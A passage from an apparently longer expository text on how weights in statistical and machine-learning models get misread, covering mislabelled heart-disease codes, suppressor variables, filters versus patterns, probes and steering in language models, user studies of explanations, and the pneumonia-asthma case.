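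The pattern does not exist, though the explanation for it is plausible. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, showed that the documentation for the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) lists the chest-pain codes in reverse order. Code 4, documented as "asymptomatic", marks patients with typical angina, which is pain behind the breastbone that comes with exertion and goes away with rest.

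The evidence for Cleveland comes from a 1986 study of the same patients, which published a logistic model with a weight of −1.10 on chest pain, coded from 1 for typical angina to 4 for no pain. Pattabhi refitted the model to the repository's file and got a weight of +1.10. Reversing the codes reproduced every published coefficient to two decimals. The 1986 study also gave the frequency of each type of pain by sex and disease, in 16 cells. None of these matches the file under the documented labels, but 15 match when the labels are reversed.

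The repository also holds data from Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach, whose raw records list the three features of typical angina separately. Of 352 patients with code 4 and complete records, 335 had all three features. Of 23 patients with code 1, supposedly "typical angina", 22 had none of them. The mistake dates back to at least Gennari (1990), who replaced the Cleveland codes with words and labelled the patients with code 4 "asympt".

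The Cleveland counts, calculated from Pattabhi's percentages, are:

| Documented label | Correct label | With disease | Without disease | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptomatic | Typical angina | 105 | 39 | 72.9% |
| Non-anginal pain | Atypical angina | 18 | 68 | 20.9% |
| Atypical angina | Non-anginal pain | 9 | 41 | 18.0% |
| Typical angina | Asymptomatic | 7 | 16 | 30.4% |

Typical angina was present in 76% of the patients with disease and 24% of those without. A logistic model with typical angina as its only feature would give it a weight of about 2.3. The MISS table almost certainly has the reversed label, since its class sizes match those in the Cleveland file and its "asymptomatic" patients have a high risk. Its points for chest pain are therefore what any cardiologist would expect.

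Selection may still explain why disease was more common among the patients who really had no pain (7 of 23, or 30.4%) than among those with non-anginal pain (9 of 50, or 18.0%). Pattabhi suggests that doctors may have referred pain-free patients only when other findings pointed to disease, but this is an inference that doesn't rest on records of why each patient was referred. Chance could also easily produce this difference, although the other three sites show the same pattern in even smaller groups.

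### Explanations for a weight that had the wrong name

Pattabhi also checked how researchers had interpreted the variable in papers that mention asymptomatic chest pain and use SHAP, a method that assigns each feature a contribution to a prediction. Of the 124 papers that Pattabhi could read, 32 stated whether a named type of pain raised or lowered the risk. Of these, 25 gave the wrong direction for the patients' true type of pain, and the reversed documentation caused the error in 22 of the 25.

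Nine of the 22 papers gave a medical reason for the backwards result. One said that the result might seem counterintuitive, but that "asymptomatic chest pain is actually the most severe out of the four types". None of the 124 papers mentioned the reversal. The search targeted papers likely to discuss this category, so the percentages do not apply to all research on these data. But the nine papers show how easily a researcher can find a reason for a weight, even when the feature is mislabeled.

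Accuracy tests could not have exposed the mistake, because a logistic model makes the same predictions whatever the codes are called, as long as new patients are coded the same way. But a doctor filling in the MISS sheet by hand would go by the name. She would tick "asymptomatic" for a man without pain and leave it blank for a man with typical angina. If the man with angina had no other listed feature, he would get a 15.5% chance of having no disease instead of 1.3%.

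Pattabhi's test of language models shows the same danger. Three small models received each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain in words and judged whether the patient had coronary disease. With the documented labels, Qwen2.5-7B had a c statistic of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. With the correct labels, it reached 0.79. The other two models improved from 0.54 to 0.78 and from 0.67 to 0.80.

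### Subtracting a reference class

Before reading any sign in a table with several classes, a reader should choose a reference class and subtract its points from every number in the row. With "no disease" as the reference and the correct name for the chest-pain type, the MISS table becomes:

| Feature | Middle class against no disease | Severe disease against no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Typical angina | +2 | +3 |
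| Normal resting electrocardiogram | −1 | −2 |
| Reversible defect on the heart scan | +2 | +3 |
| No calcified major vessels on X-ray | −2 | −3 |
| ST depression below 2.2 | −1 | −2 |
| Baseline | +1 | +1 |

The signs now match medical expectations. A reversible defect multiplies the odds of severe disease versus no disease by e³, or about 20.

Each number still compares only two classes. The middle class gets +2 for a reversible defect, but in the patient with no other listed feature, the defect lowers that class's probability from 42.2% to 26.5%, because severe disease gets more points. In a patient with a normal electrocardiogram, no calcified vessels, a small ST depression and no typical angina, a reversible defect raises the middle class's probability from 4.7% to 25.9%. So the same row can raise or lower the probability of the middle class, depending on the patient's other features.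 To find out which, a reader has to calculate the probabilities with and without the feature.

Designers could do the subtraction before publishing a table. Grzeszczyk and colleagues are instead considering giving every class the same baseline. That would make the last row easier to read but would not determine the signs in the other rows, because a designer could still add the same number to all the points for a feature.

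Subtraction corrects the predictive reading of a table but not a causal one. Typical angina still has +2 and +3, even though it is an effect of the disease, as fever is in the influenza example.

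## Weights on features that carry no information about the outcome

A feature can get a large weight even if it has no association with the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It gets this weight because it cancels noise in another feature.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with recordings of brain activity. Suppose a researcher wants to tell from two sensors whether a person is doing a task. Sensor 1 picks up the brain's response to the task, s, but also the person's heartbeat, d. Sensor 2 picks up only the heartbeat:

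x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting one reading from the other leaves the signal the researcher wants, x₁ − x₂ = s, so the best weights are +1 and −1. They are equally large, although sensor 2 contains no information about the task and would be useless by itself. According to Haufe and colleagues, the two weights show only that at least one of the sensors contains the signal.

Sensor 2 becomes informative only once we know the reading on sensor 1. If that reading is 10 on two occasions, the occasion with the stronger heartbeat must have had the weaker response. Sensor 1 is a collider because the response and the heartbeat both affect it. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which studies measures of feature importance, describes suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

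The same thing happens with words. Suppose an analyst wants to pick out accident reports about carbon monoxide. Engines running indoors produce the gas, so the word "engine" is a useful sign, but fire engines turn up at accidents of every kind. Suppose each mention of a fire engine adds 0.5 to the log-odds and each mention of any other engine adds 2. If the model counts the word "engine" and the phrase "fire engine", it will have these weights:

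2 × (other engines) + 0.5 × (fire engines) = 2 × (all engines) − 1.5 × (fire engines)

"Fire engine" gets a weight of −1.5, although it is a weak sign of carbon monoxide. If it were equally common in both sets of reports, and so no sign of carbon monoxide, its weight would be −2. Miratrix and Ackerman describe this kind of offsetting weight. The phrase need not be rare in the reports of interest, only rarer than one would expect from the related word.

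### A suppressor with a large positive weight

Miratrix and Ackerman's remedy of allowing only positive weights would remove "fire engine" from the model, but some suppressors have positive weights. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, a researcher wants to tell whether someone is imagining a movement of the left hand or the right. The average readings on the two sensors are (1.5, 0) for one hand and (−1.5, 0) for the other, so sensor 2 has the same average for both. Within each class, the readings follow a normal distribution with this covariance matrix:

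| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| Sensor 2 | −0.30 | 0.15 |

The variances are on the diagonal. The −0.30 means that when one sensor reads high, the other tends to read low. For two classes of this kind, the best weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the class averages:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

To invert a two-by-two matrix, swap the numbers on the diagonal, reverse the signs of the other two and divide everything by the determinant. The determinant is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so the rows of the inverse are (0.15, 0.30) / 0.063 and (0.30, 1.02) / 0.063. The difference between the class averages is (3, 0), so only the first number in each row counts:

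weight on sensor 1 = 3 × 0.15 / 0.063 = 7.1

weight on sensor 2 = 3 × 0.30 / 0.063 = 14.3

Sensor 2 gets twice the weight of sensor 1. A logistic model with enough data would reach the same weights.

The covariances explain why. Within a class, each extra unit on sensor 2 goes with a reading on sensor 1 that is 0.30 / 0.15 = 2 units lower on average. Adding twice the reading of sensor 2 cancels this part of the noise. The variance within each class falls from 1.02 to

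1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42

while the class averages stay 3 units apart. If the classes are equally common, the share of wrong guesses falls from about 7% to about 1%.

The ratio of 1 to 2 depends on the units, because sensor 2 varies much less than sensor 1. If the researcher standardises both sensors, the weight on sensor 2 is 43% of the weight on sensor 1, which is still substantial for a sensor whose readings have the same distribution in both classes.

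### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter and a pattern. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the features. It has to pick up the signal and cancel the noise, and we can't tell which of the two a weight is for by looking at that weight alone. A pattern lists how strongly the signal appears in each feature, and with which sign.

Whether someone needs the filter or the pattern depends on their purpose. An engineer building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals needs a good filter. A surgeon trying to avoid damaging the tissue behind some mental function needs the pattern, and might cut in the wrong place if she relied on the filter.

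A short calculation converts a filter into a pattern:

pattern = (covariance matrix of the features × weights) / variance of the model's output

Each entry in the result is the slope of a straight line that predicts one feature from the model's output. The covariance matrix has to cover all cases together, not each class separately. If the two hands are equally common in the example, the gap between their averages adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of sensor 1, which becomes 3.27. The other numbers stay the same. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can use 1 and 2:

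sensor 1: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

sensor 2: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The variance of the output is 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67. Dividing each sensor's covariance with the output by this variance gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows the signal in sensor 1 and none in sensor 2. The heartbeat example also gives (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distracting source 60% and other noise 30%. They fitted logistic models to 100 such datasets and compared the weights with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for ordinary logistic regression, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a penalty on the squared weights. After they converted the weights into patterns, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

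All the filters had large weights in a corner of the sensor grid where there was no signal. These weights were stable across datasets, so a significance test would not have identified those sensors as uninformative. The lasso selected fewer sensors, but some of them still recorded nothing about the task. A short scoring system can contain a suppressor for the same reason.

### How often suppressors get high weights

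In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) reply that the examples from Haufe and colleagues are special cases with a weak signal. To find out how common the problem is, they took five minutes of recordings from electrodes inside the skull of an epilepsy patient at rest. They cut the recordings into short trials, labelled each trial A or B at random and added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels in the A trials. This gave them data with real noise and a known set of channels that carried the difference.

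They varied the strength of the signal and the number of channels that carried it, and trained two kinds of linear classifier. Channels without the signal got misleadingly high weights only when the signal was weak compared with the noise, and even then they seldom ranked among the top ten. Tests of one channel at a time, which researchers often treat as the ground truth, also produced false positives, mostly when the signal was strong.

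This is good evidence that suppressors don't make every set of weights misleading, but it comes from one patient's brain. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary how the channels correlated with each other, and those correlations determine how much noise a suppressor can cancel. A strong signal doesn't always protect the weights. In the two-hands example, doubling the distance between the class averages would double both weights and leave their ratio at 1 to 2.

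The researchers conclude that weights can sometimes stand in for the true signal, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell when they do. Many medical outcomes are hard to predict, so clinical scores may often rely on the kind of weak signals that caused problems in the researchers' tests.

### What a pattern permits one to conclude about causes

Converting weights into a pattern removes suppressors, but the pattern still shows association, not cause. For ordinary least squares, Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the outcome, which a researcher could compute one feature at a time. A barometer doesn't cause storms, but it would have a large entry in a pattern for them. A sore chest would have a positive entry in a pattern for the infection discussed earlier, although its weight was zero once the model included coughing.

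A pattern can also miss causes. Suppose a corridor lamp has a switch at each end, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, so both switches have a zero in the pattern, even though flicking either one turns the lamp on or off. *cc-Shapley* also warns that measures of one feature at a time overlook features that matter only in combination.

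In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions can be drawn from each kind of model. An encoding model predicts the features from the condition, such as brain activity from the picture a person is looking at. A pattern belongs to an encoding model. A decoding model predicts the condition from the features, as a scoring system does when it predicts a stroke or an arrest from facts about a person.

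The conclusions also depend on whether the condition or the features came first. If an experimenter chooses the condition at random and then measures the features, any feature associated with the condition must be an effect of it. If the features come first, as in most risk scores, an associated feature may be a cause of the outcome or may only share a cause with it. In both settings, a decoding model alone is not enough to establish a feature's causal role. A feature that improves the prediction may be a suppressor, and a cause may add nothing to the prediction if it acts entirely through another feature in the model.

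Comparing the two kinds of model allows firmer conclusions:

| Associated with the condition or outcome | Improves a prediction from the other features | Randomised condition came first | Features came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect | Possible cause |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |
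| No | No | Not an effect | Not a cause |

Suppressors are in the third row. "Direct" means direct relative to the features in the model, so adding a feature can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. If diabetes is associated with stroke and improves the prediction, it belongs in the top row, and we can say only that it might be a cause.

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to data from 18 men, whom they told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They found evidence that the instruction affected some higher brain areas, including the precuneus, only through other brain processes.

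The rules apply only if the researcher can detect every association and no influences cancel out or are hidden. The corridor lamp doesn't meet this condition, because each switch affects the light without being associated with it. In a small dataset, a feature may also seem unrelated to the outcome because there are too few cases to detect the association.

### Suppressors in explanations of complex models

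Haufe and colleagues wrote about linear models but warned that nonlinear ones have the same problem. More recent work has found it in methods for explaining complex models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) repeats the example of a signal plus noise and notes that common explanation methods also give importance to suppressors. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) explains that parts of a photograph's background can be suppressors, because a model could use the lighting recorded there to correct its reading of the object in front.

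*Feature salience* (2026) describes two consequences. Scientists who use these explanations to look for causes will get false positives. People who use them to decide what to change, perhaps after a bank has refused them a loan, may get advice that cannot work.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* examines whitening as a possible remedy. Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which makes a filter proportional to its pattern. In the two-hands example with standardised sensors, whitening that keeps each new feature as close as possible to the old one reduces the second weight from 43% of the first to 23%. The weight doesn't reach zero because each new feature is a mixture of both sensors. The pattern is correct for the mixtures, but a reader who mistakes the second mixture for sensor 2 will still be misled.

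### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. In a language model, the activations at one point form a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to predict, for example, whether a sentence is true.

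Researchers can test a probe's weights by steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the hidden state and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. A comparable test is rarely possible with a diagnosis such as diabetes. If the probe's weights showed what causes the behaviour, they should also be a good direction for steering.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models with two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. They calculated a range of directions with the formula from the two-hands example plus one extra term:

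w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is zero, the formula gives the filter. When λ is very large, the correlations between features stop mattering, and the direction is the difference between the class averages, which is the pattern. In the two-hands example, setting λ to the average of the two variances (0.585) changes the ratio of the weights from 1:2 to about 1:0.4.

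In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for prediction was closer to the filter than the best direction for steering was. The best probes had c statistics of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in averages. But for truthfulness, the best probes shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in averages did. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that equally disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text, so the difference was not due to steering harder in one direction.

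Sentiment was a partial exception. The best probes steered about as well as the difference in averages, and some directions in between steered 27% to 56% better. When the researchers used matching texts for prediction and steering, that advantage disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar gap with conflicting instructions, such as whether to answer in plain text or in a data format. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 when used for steering, while an average of several probes scored 0.530. So probe weights can sometimes steer well, but accuracy at separating the cases did not show which direction would.

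Shafran and Geva (2026) offer an explanation in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. A language model's output is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, but a probe can use information from any direction. When they trained probes that could use only those few directions, the typical improvement in steering ranged from 17% to 118% across four models, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of the information the ordinary probes had used was therefore unnecessary for prediction and had little effect on the model's behaviour.

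The effect of a direction also depends on the input. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) steered with averages of hidden states rather than probe weights, because probe weights also cancel noise. Using a separate direction for each question raised one model's accuracy from 46% to 85%, but they needed the correct answers to construct these directions. Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%.

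Steering with a pattern can even change behaviour in the wrong direction. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model about real and invented places, for example the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but when the researchers steered the model with the difference between the average activations for each kind, it refused less often and made up more facts.

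They had more success with output format. One direction detected whether the model would put formatting marks around its answer, and adding that direction removed the marks every time. They had taken it from the weights the model uses to choose its next word, rather than from average activations. They also found that the angle between a direction that detects a behaviour and one that controls it did not predict which behaviours are steerable.

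## What experiments show about how people read weights

The warnings about causal misreading rest on little direct evidence. Grzeszczyk and colleagues did not test any readers, and Bonvini and colleagues only suspect that people commonly mistake importance scores for causes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal claims from published papers, such as the claim that a feature with a higher score matters more in the world. The list shows that researchers make this mistake, but the paper doesn't count the claims, so we can't tell from it how common the mistake is.

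Experiments have measured whether people can work out a model's predictions, whether they infer causes from it, and whether it changes their decisions. Good results on one of these measures are weak evidence about the others. A doctor could add up a CHADS2 score perfectly and still believe that every item causes strokes, or she could believe this and never act on it.

### Working out what the model will predict

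In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online crowd workers. The workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

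The workers guessed each prediction before they saw it. Those who saw two weights guessed best, while those who saw eight did worse than even people who saw no weights, perhaps because eight were too much to take in. A scoring system's output is easier to predict, since the user can add up the points instead of estimating.

Specialists have trouble too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Each saw charts from either SHAP, the method from the heart-disease papers, or a generalised additive model, which works like a linear model but gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores meant in a chart explaining one prediction, and 1.9% could do so for a chart of overall importance. Those who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than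 those who used SHAP.

The researchers also recorded education twice in a dataset, under two names, and watched 11 data scientists work with it. The duplication splits education's importance between the two features and makes each look minor. Three of the 11 noticed the duplication.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Practitioners with ready-made explanatory charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers think people stop at the first plausible answer. As an example, they take a 37-year-old woman who survived the Titanic and ask what change would make a model predict that she died. A cheaper ticket would change the prediction. Making her 70 sounds right, because older passengers were less likely to survive,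 but it doesn't change the prediction because she travelled first class.

Another error is confusing a weight with a contribution. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. A SHAP chart showed how much each feature had raised or lowered one applicant's score, and all nine read this correctly. But four also thought the chart showed what would happen if a feature increased. One said that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them".

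The chart doesn't support this conclusion. For a linear model, SHAP usually calculates

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Suppose a model adds 2 points for each year of credit history and subtracts 3 for each late payment:

| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Average value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | +2 | 4 | 10 | −12 |
| Late payments | −3 | 4 | 1 | −9 |

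Both contributions are negative, but a longer history would raise the score and more late payments would lower it further. The weights show the right direction in both rows, so a reader of a two-class score sheet can avoid this error.

### Finding causes in the charts

People often draw conclusions about the world from a model without noticing. *EUCA* (2021) describes how lay participants used explanations of predictions about health and house prices. When they wanted a better outcome, they tended to assume that the features were causes, and only a few wanted stronger evidence. One said: "I can not change my age, but I'm able to reduce my weights." This participant distinguished features that people can change from those they can't, but did not distinguish causes from markers. Losing weight may be good advice, but a predictive model alone can't show that.

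Data scientists also give causal explanations. In Kaur and colleagues' 2020 survey, one respondent approved of a model that predicted higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they are "more likely to inherit assets". The charts showed only that being widowed raised the prediction.

The same researchers had also changed the data, replacing the real age with 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at exactly that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists they observed questioned the spike. One who accepted it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

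The researchers showed some survey respondents charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions about it or the data. One went through the features on a rearranged chart and concluded that the prediction "makes actual sense". The nine heart-disease papers that gave medical reasons for a mislabelled type of chest pain made a similar mistake.

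These remarks show how easily people find a reason for a weight. The researchers were studying how well people understood the tools, so we can't tell from the remarks how many people believe that a feature is a cause.

### One sentence about Tom

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, came closer to measuring causal beliefs. They asked 93 adults in Britain and Ireland, recruited through a paid research website, to advise a friend named Tom who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine features. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise salaries. Others, such as a penthouse apartment, are more likely to result from a high salary, and an office plant is probably unrelated to salary.

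One group considered only the features. A second group also learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each feature, a statement of what the system would have predicted if Tom had differed in that feature. For example, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The researchers invented these statements for the experiment.

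All participants rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each feature to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire each feature to raise his salary.

The counterfactuals led people to recommend the changes more strongly, but not to expect a closer link between the features and salaries. This suggests that the extra sentence changed beliefs about causes. Plants were equally cheap in all three groups, so the stronger recommendations can't be explained by people suggesting a cheap plant on the faint chance that it helps.

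The effect was small overall, with differences between the groups accounting for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers also found no significant effect for the degree or for the choice between public and private employment, which people already recommended strongly.

A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same effect. People who saw only the prediction also gave stronger recommendations than people who had heard nothing about an AI system. A prediction alone may therefore encourage a causal reading, although the first experiment found no such difference.

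The participants read sentences rather than weights, but anyone with a score sheet can write the same kind of sentence. A patient might have 4 points on CHADS2, one of them for diabetes. If she did not have diabetes, her score would be 3. That sentence is true of the score, just as the sentence about the office plant was true of the imaginary AI system. If people respond to both in the same way, they will overestimate how much treating her diabetes would reduce her risk of stroke.

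The wording beside a weight may matter too. "Increases risk" describes a change, "linked to" describes only an association, and "risk factor" can mean either. A reader could take any of the three as causal, but none of these experiments compared them. The experiments also don't show how often health researchers go from reporting an association to giving advice.

### Whether people decide differently

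Misreading a weight as a cause matters most when someone is deciding what to change. Many experiments on decisions ask participants for forecasts instead, and for forecasting, a feature that only correlates with the outcome can be as useful as one that causes it.

In the apartment experiments, workers saw the model's prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw a two-feature model with its weights followed the model no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. On ordinary apartments, the workers would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

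Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues checked this with a second measure, called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million, she has moved halfway to the prediction, so her weight of advice is 0.5. Again, the researchers found no meaningful difference between the two groups.

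Seeing the weights did affect people's estimates when the model was badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms an apartment had. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who didn't.

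They might have taken $350,000 to be what a bathroom really adds to the price. The researchers think it is more likely that the display distracted them. In a later experiment, some workers read a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. The note did not mention causes, so it probably worked by drawing attention to the odd layout.

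People also compare weights with what they already believe. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports a study in which participants thought aloud as they used explanations of a model. When they disagreed with how the model used a feature, they took the disagreement as a reason to doubt its prediction. This is a reasonable way to check for data errors, but it can mislead people about a suppressor, which can improve the predictions even when its weight looks strange.

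Such beliefs may have affected real decisions at a public employment service in the European Union. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment there with 156 counsellors, who assessed whether newly unemployed people were likely to be out of work for a year or more. An algorithm rated each person's risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellor could keep or replace the rating. Counsellors at three randomly chosen job centres also saw the six features that contributed most, according to SHAP. Those at three other centres saw only the rating and a probability.

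The researchers later compared the counsellors' assessments with what happened to the job seekers. Counsellors made worse decisions when the display included a feature that conflicted with their earlier beliefs. Wan and colleagues call this "causal overattribution". They think the display makes counsellors focus on the disputed feature, so they give it too much causal importance and neglect the others.

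The experiment is valuable because the decisions were real, but it is weak evidence that the counsellors misread causes. The researchers worked out what causal picture counsellors would take from the algorithm by fitting a short linear model to its predictions. This method assumes that counsellors turn associations into causes, which a test would need to show. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, describes the problem as prior beliefs leaking into decisions, which could happen without any causal misreading. Local differences could also have affected the results, since there were only three job centres in each group.

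### Tests of warnings

Tešić and Hahn tested a warning in their second experiment. Half of the participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a feature correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause one. For participants who saw counterfactuals, the note added that these also described correlations. The note lowered that group's recommendations to about the level of participants who saw only the prediction. It made no significant difference in the other groups.

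This is encouraging, but the participants saw the note on its own page and then again before they answered. The warning about MISS appears in a research paper, where a doctor filling in a score sheet may never see it. The participants also gave their advice within minutes of reading the note, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last.

Xuan and colleagues tested a more elaborate remedy with 316 crowd workers. Each worker saw one of two kinds of chart about credit applicants. One was the SHAP chart from the interviews. The other, an individual conditional expectation chart, shows how the prediction for one person changes as a single feature varies. The workers then answered ten questions. For six of them, the chart did not contain the information needed, so the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

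Some workers had only the chart and a brief note about it. Others first practised with a chatbot that explained why they could not answer certain questions from the chart. A third group practised with a chatbot that also gave them a different chart they could use to answer those questions. Nobody had a chatbot during the test.

| Correct answers | Chart only | Chatbot explained the limits | Chatbot also gave a suitable chart |
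|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, questions it could not answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Conditional expectation, questions it could not answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP, questions it could answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

The workers' scores also rose on the questions that the SHAP chart could answer. Those scores would have fallen if the workers had simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. People who used a chatbot spent about five or six minutes longer on the study, so some of the improvement may come from the extra practice.

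Even with the full remedy, workers gave wrong answers to about a third of the questions that their SHAP chart could not answer. These questions were also about the model, such as whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants. The results suggest that people can learn the limits of a chart, but not that the same training would stop them from mistaking a marker for a cause.

### Judges and the points in a scoring system

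Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers, other lay people or data scientists. But Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, studied eight sitting American judges. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system for people awaiting trial. It uses whole-number weights for facts such as age and earlier convictions to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again.

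The judges decided what to do with imaginary defendants and then saw counterfactuals, for example that the recommendation would have been different with one fewer conviction. At first they thought the defendant's record had changed. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored the counterfactuals, because their job was to judge the actual person. None of the counterfactuals changed a decision, even after the researchers coached the judges on using them.

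The participants who advised Tom had responded to counterfactuals very differently from the judges. The tasks may explain the difference, since the participants were looking for something Tom could change, while a judge cannot remove a past conviction. Eight judges are also too few to represent the profession. The study tested only whether counterfactuals affect decisions, so it doesn't show whether judges think the points measure causes.

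None of these experiments directly tested whether people read the points in a scoring system as causes, and none included doctors using a clinical score. Doctors might misread points less often than lay people because they have learned about confounding, or more often because they can think of a mechanism for almost any item.

An experiment could test whether doctors read a feature's points as its causal effect by using an invented disease and an unfamiliar feature. Doctors already know from other evidence that high blood pressure causes strokes, so asking them about it would not show how they read the points. In the experiment, some doctors would see 1 point beside the unfamiliar feature and others would see 4, and all of them would estimate how much removing the feature would lower a patient's risk. If the doctors who saw 4 points gave larger estimates, they would be treating the points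 as a measure of the feature's effect.

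## Clinical scores: treatment effects and race terms read as risk

Hospital records show how patients fared after treatment. If one group gets better care than the rest, that care lowers the group's death rate, and a model fitted to the records gives the group a lower weight. The weight predicts risk well for patients who will get the same care, but it becomes dangerous when a doctor takes it as a reason to give them less care.

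### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a group based at the University of Pittsburgh wanted to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Pneumonia had caused more than 900,000 American hospital admissions in 1987, costing over $3 billion, and people with mild cases would usually be more comfortable at home.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 features that they knew or suspected to be associated with death, such as age, asthma, breathing rate and blood tests. Each model was trained on 9,847 of the patients and tested on the other 4,352. All eight did about equally well. Among the 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

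One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. To make it cautious, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, set a higher penalty when a patient labelled low-risk died than when a patient labelled high-risk survived. With a penalty 30 times as high, the rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died, about the 1% rate that the project's doctors considered acceptable.

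One rule stated that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Neither of these papers mentions it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project, describes the rule and reports that the logistic model also gave asthma a negative weight. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the group decided not to use them on patients. Since the rules contained the asthma pattern, the networks had surely learned it too, and nobody could tell what similar patterns they contained. In the logistic model, anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

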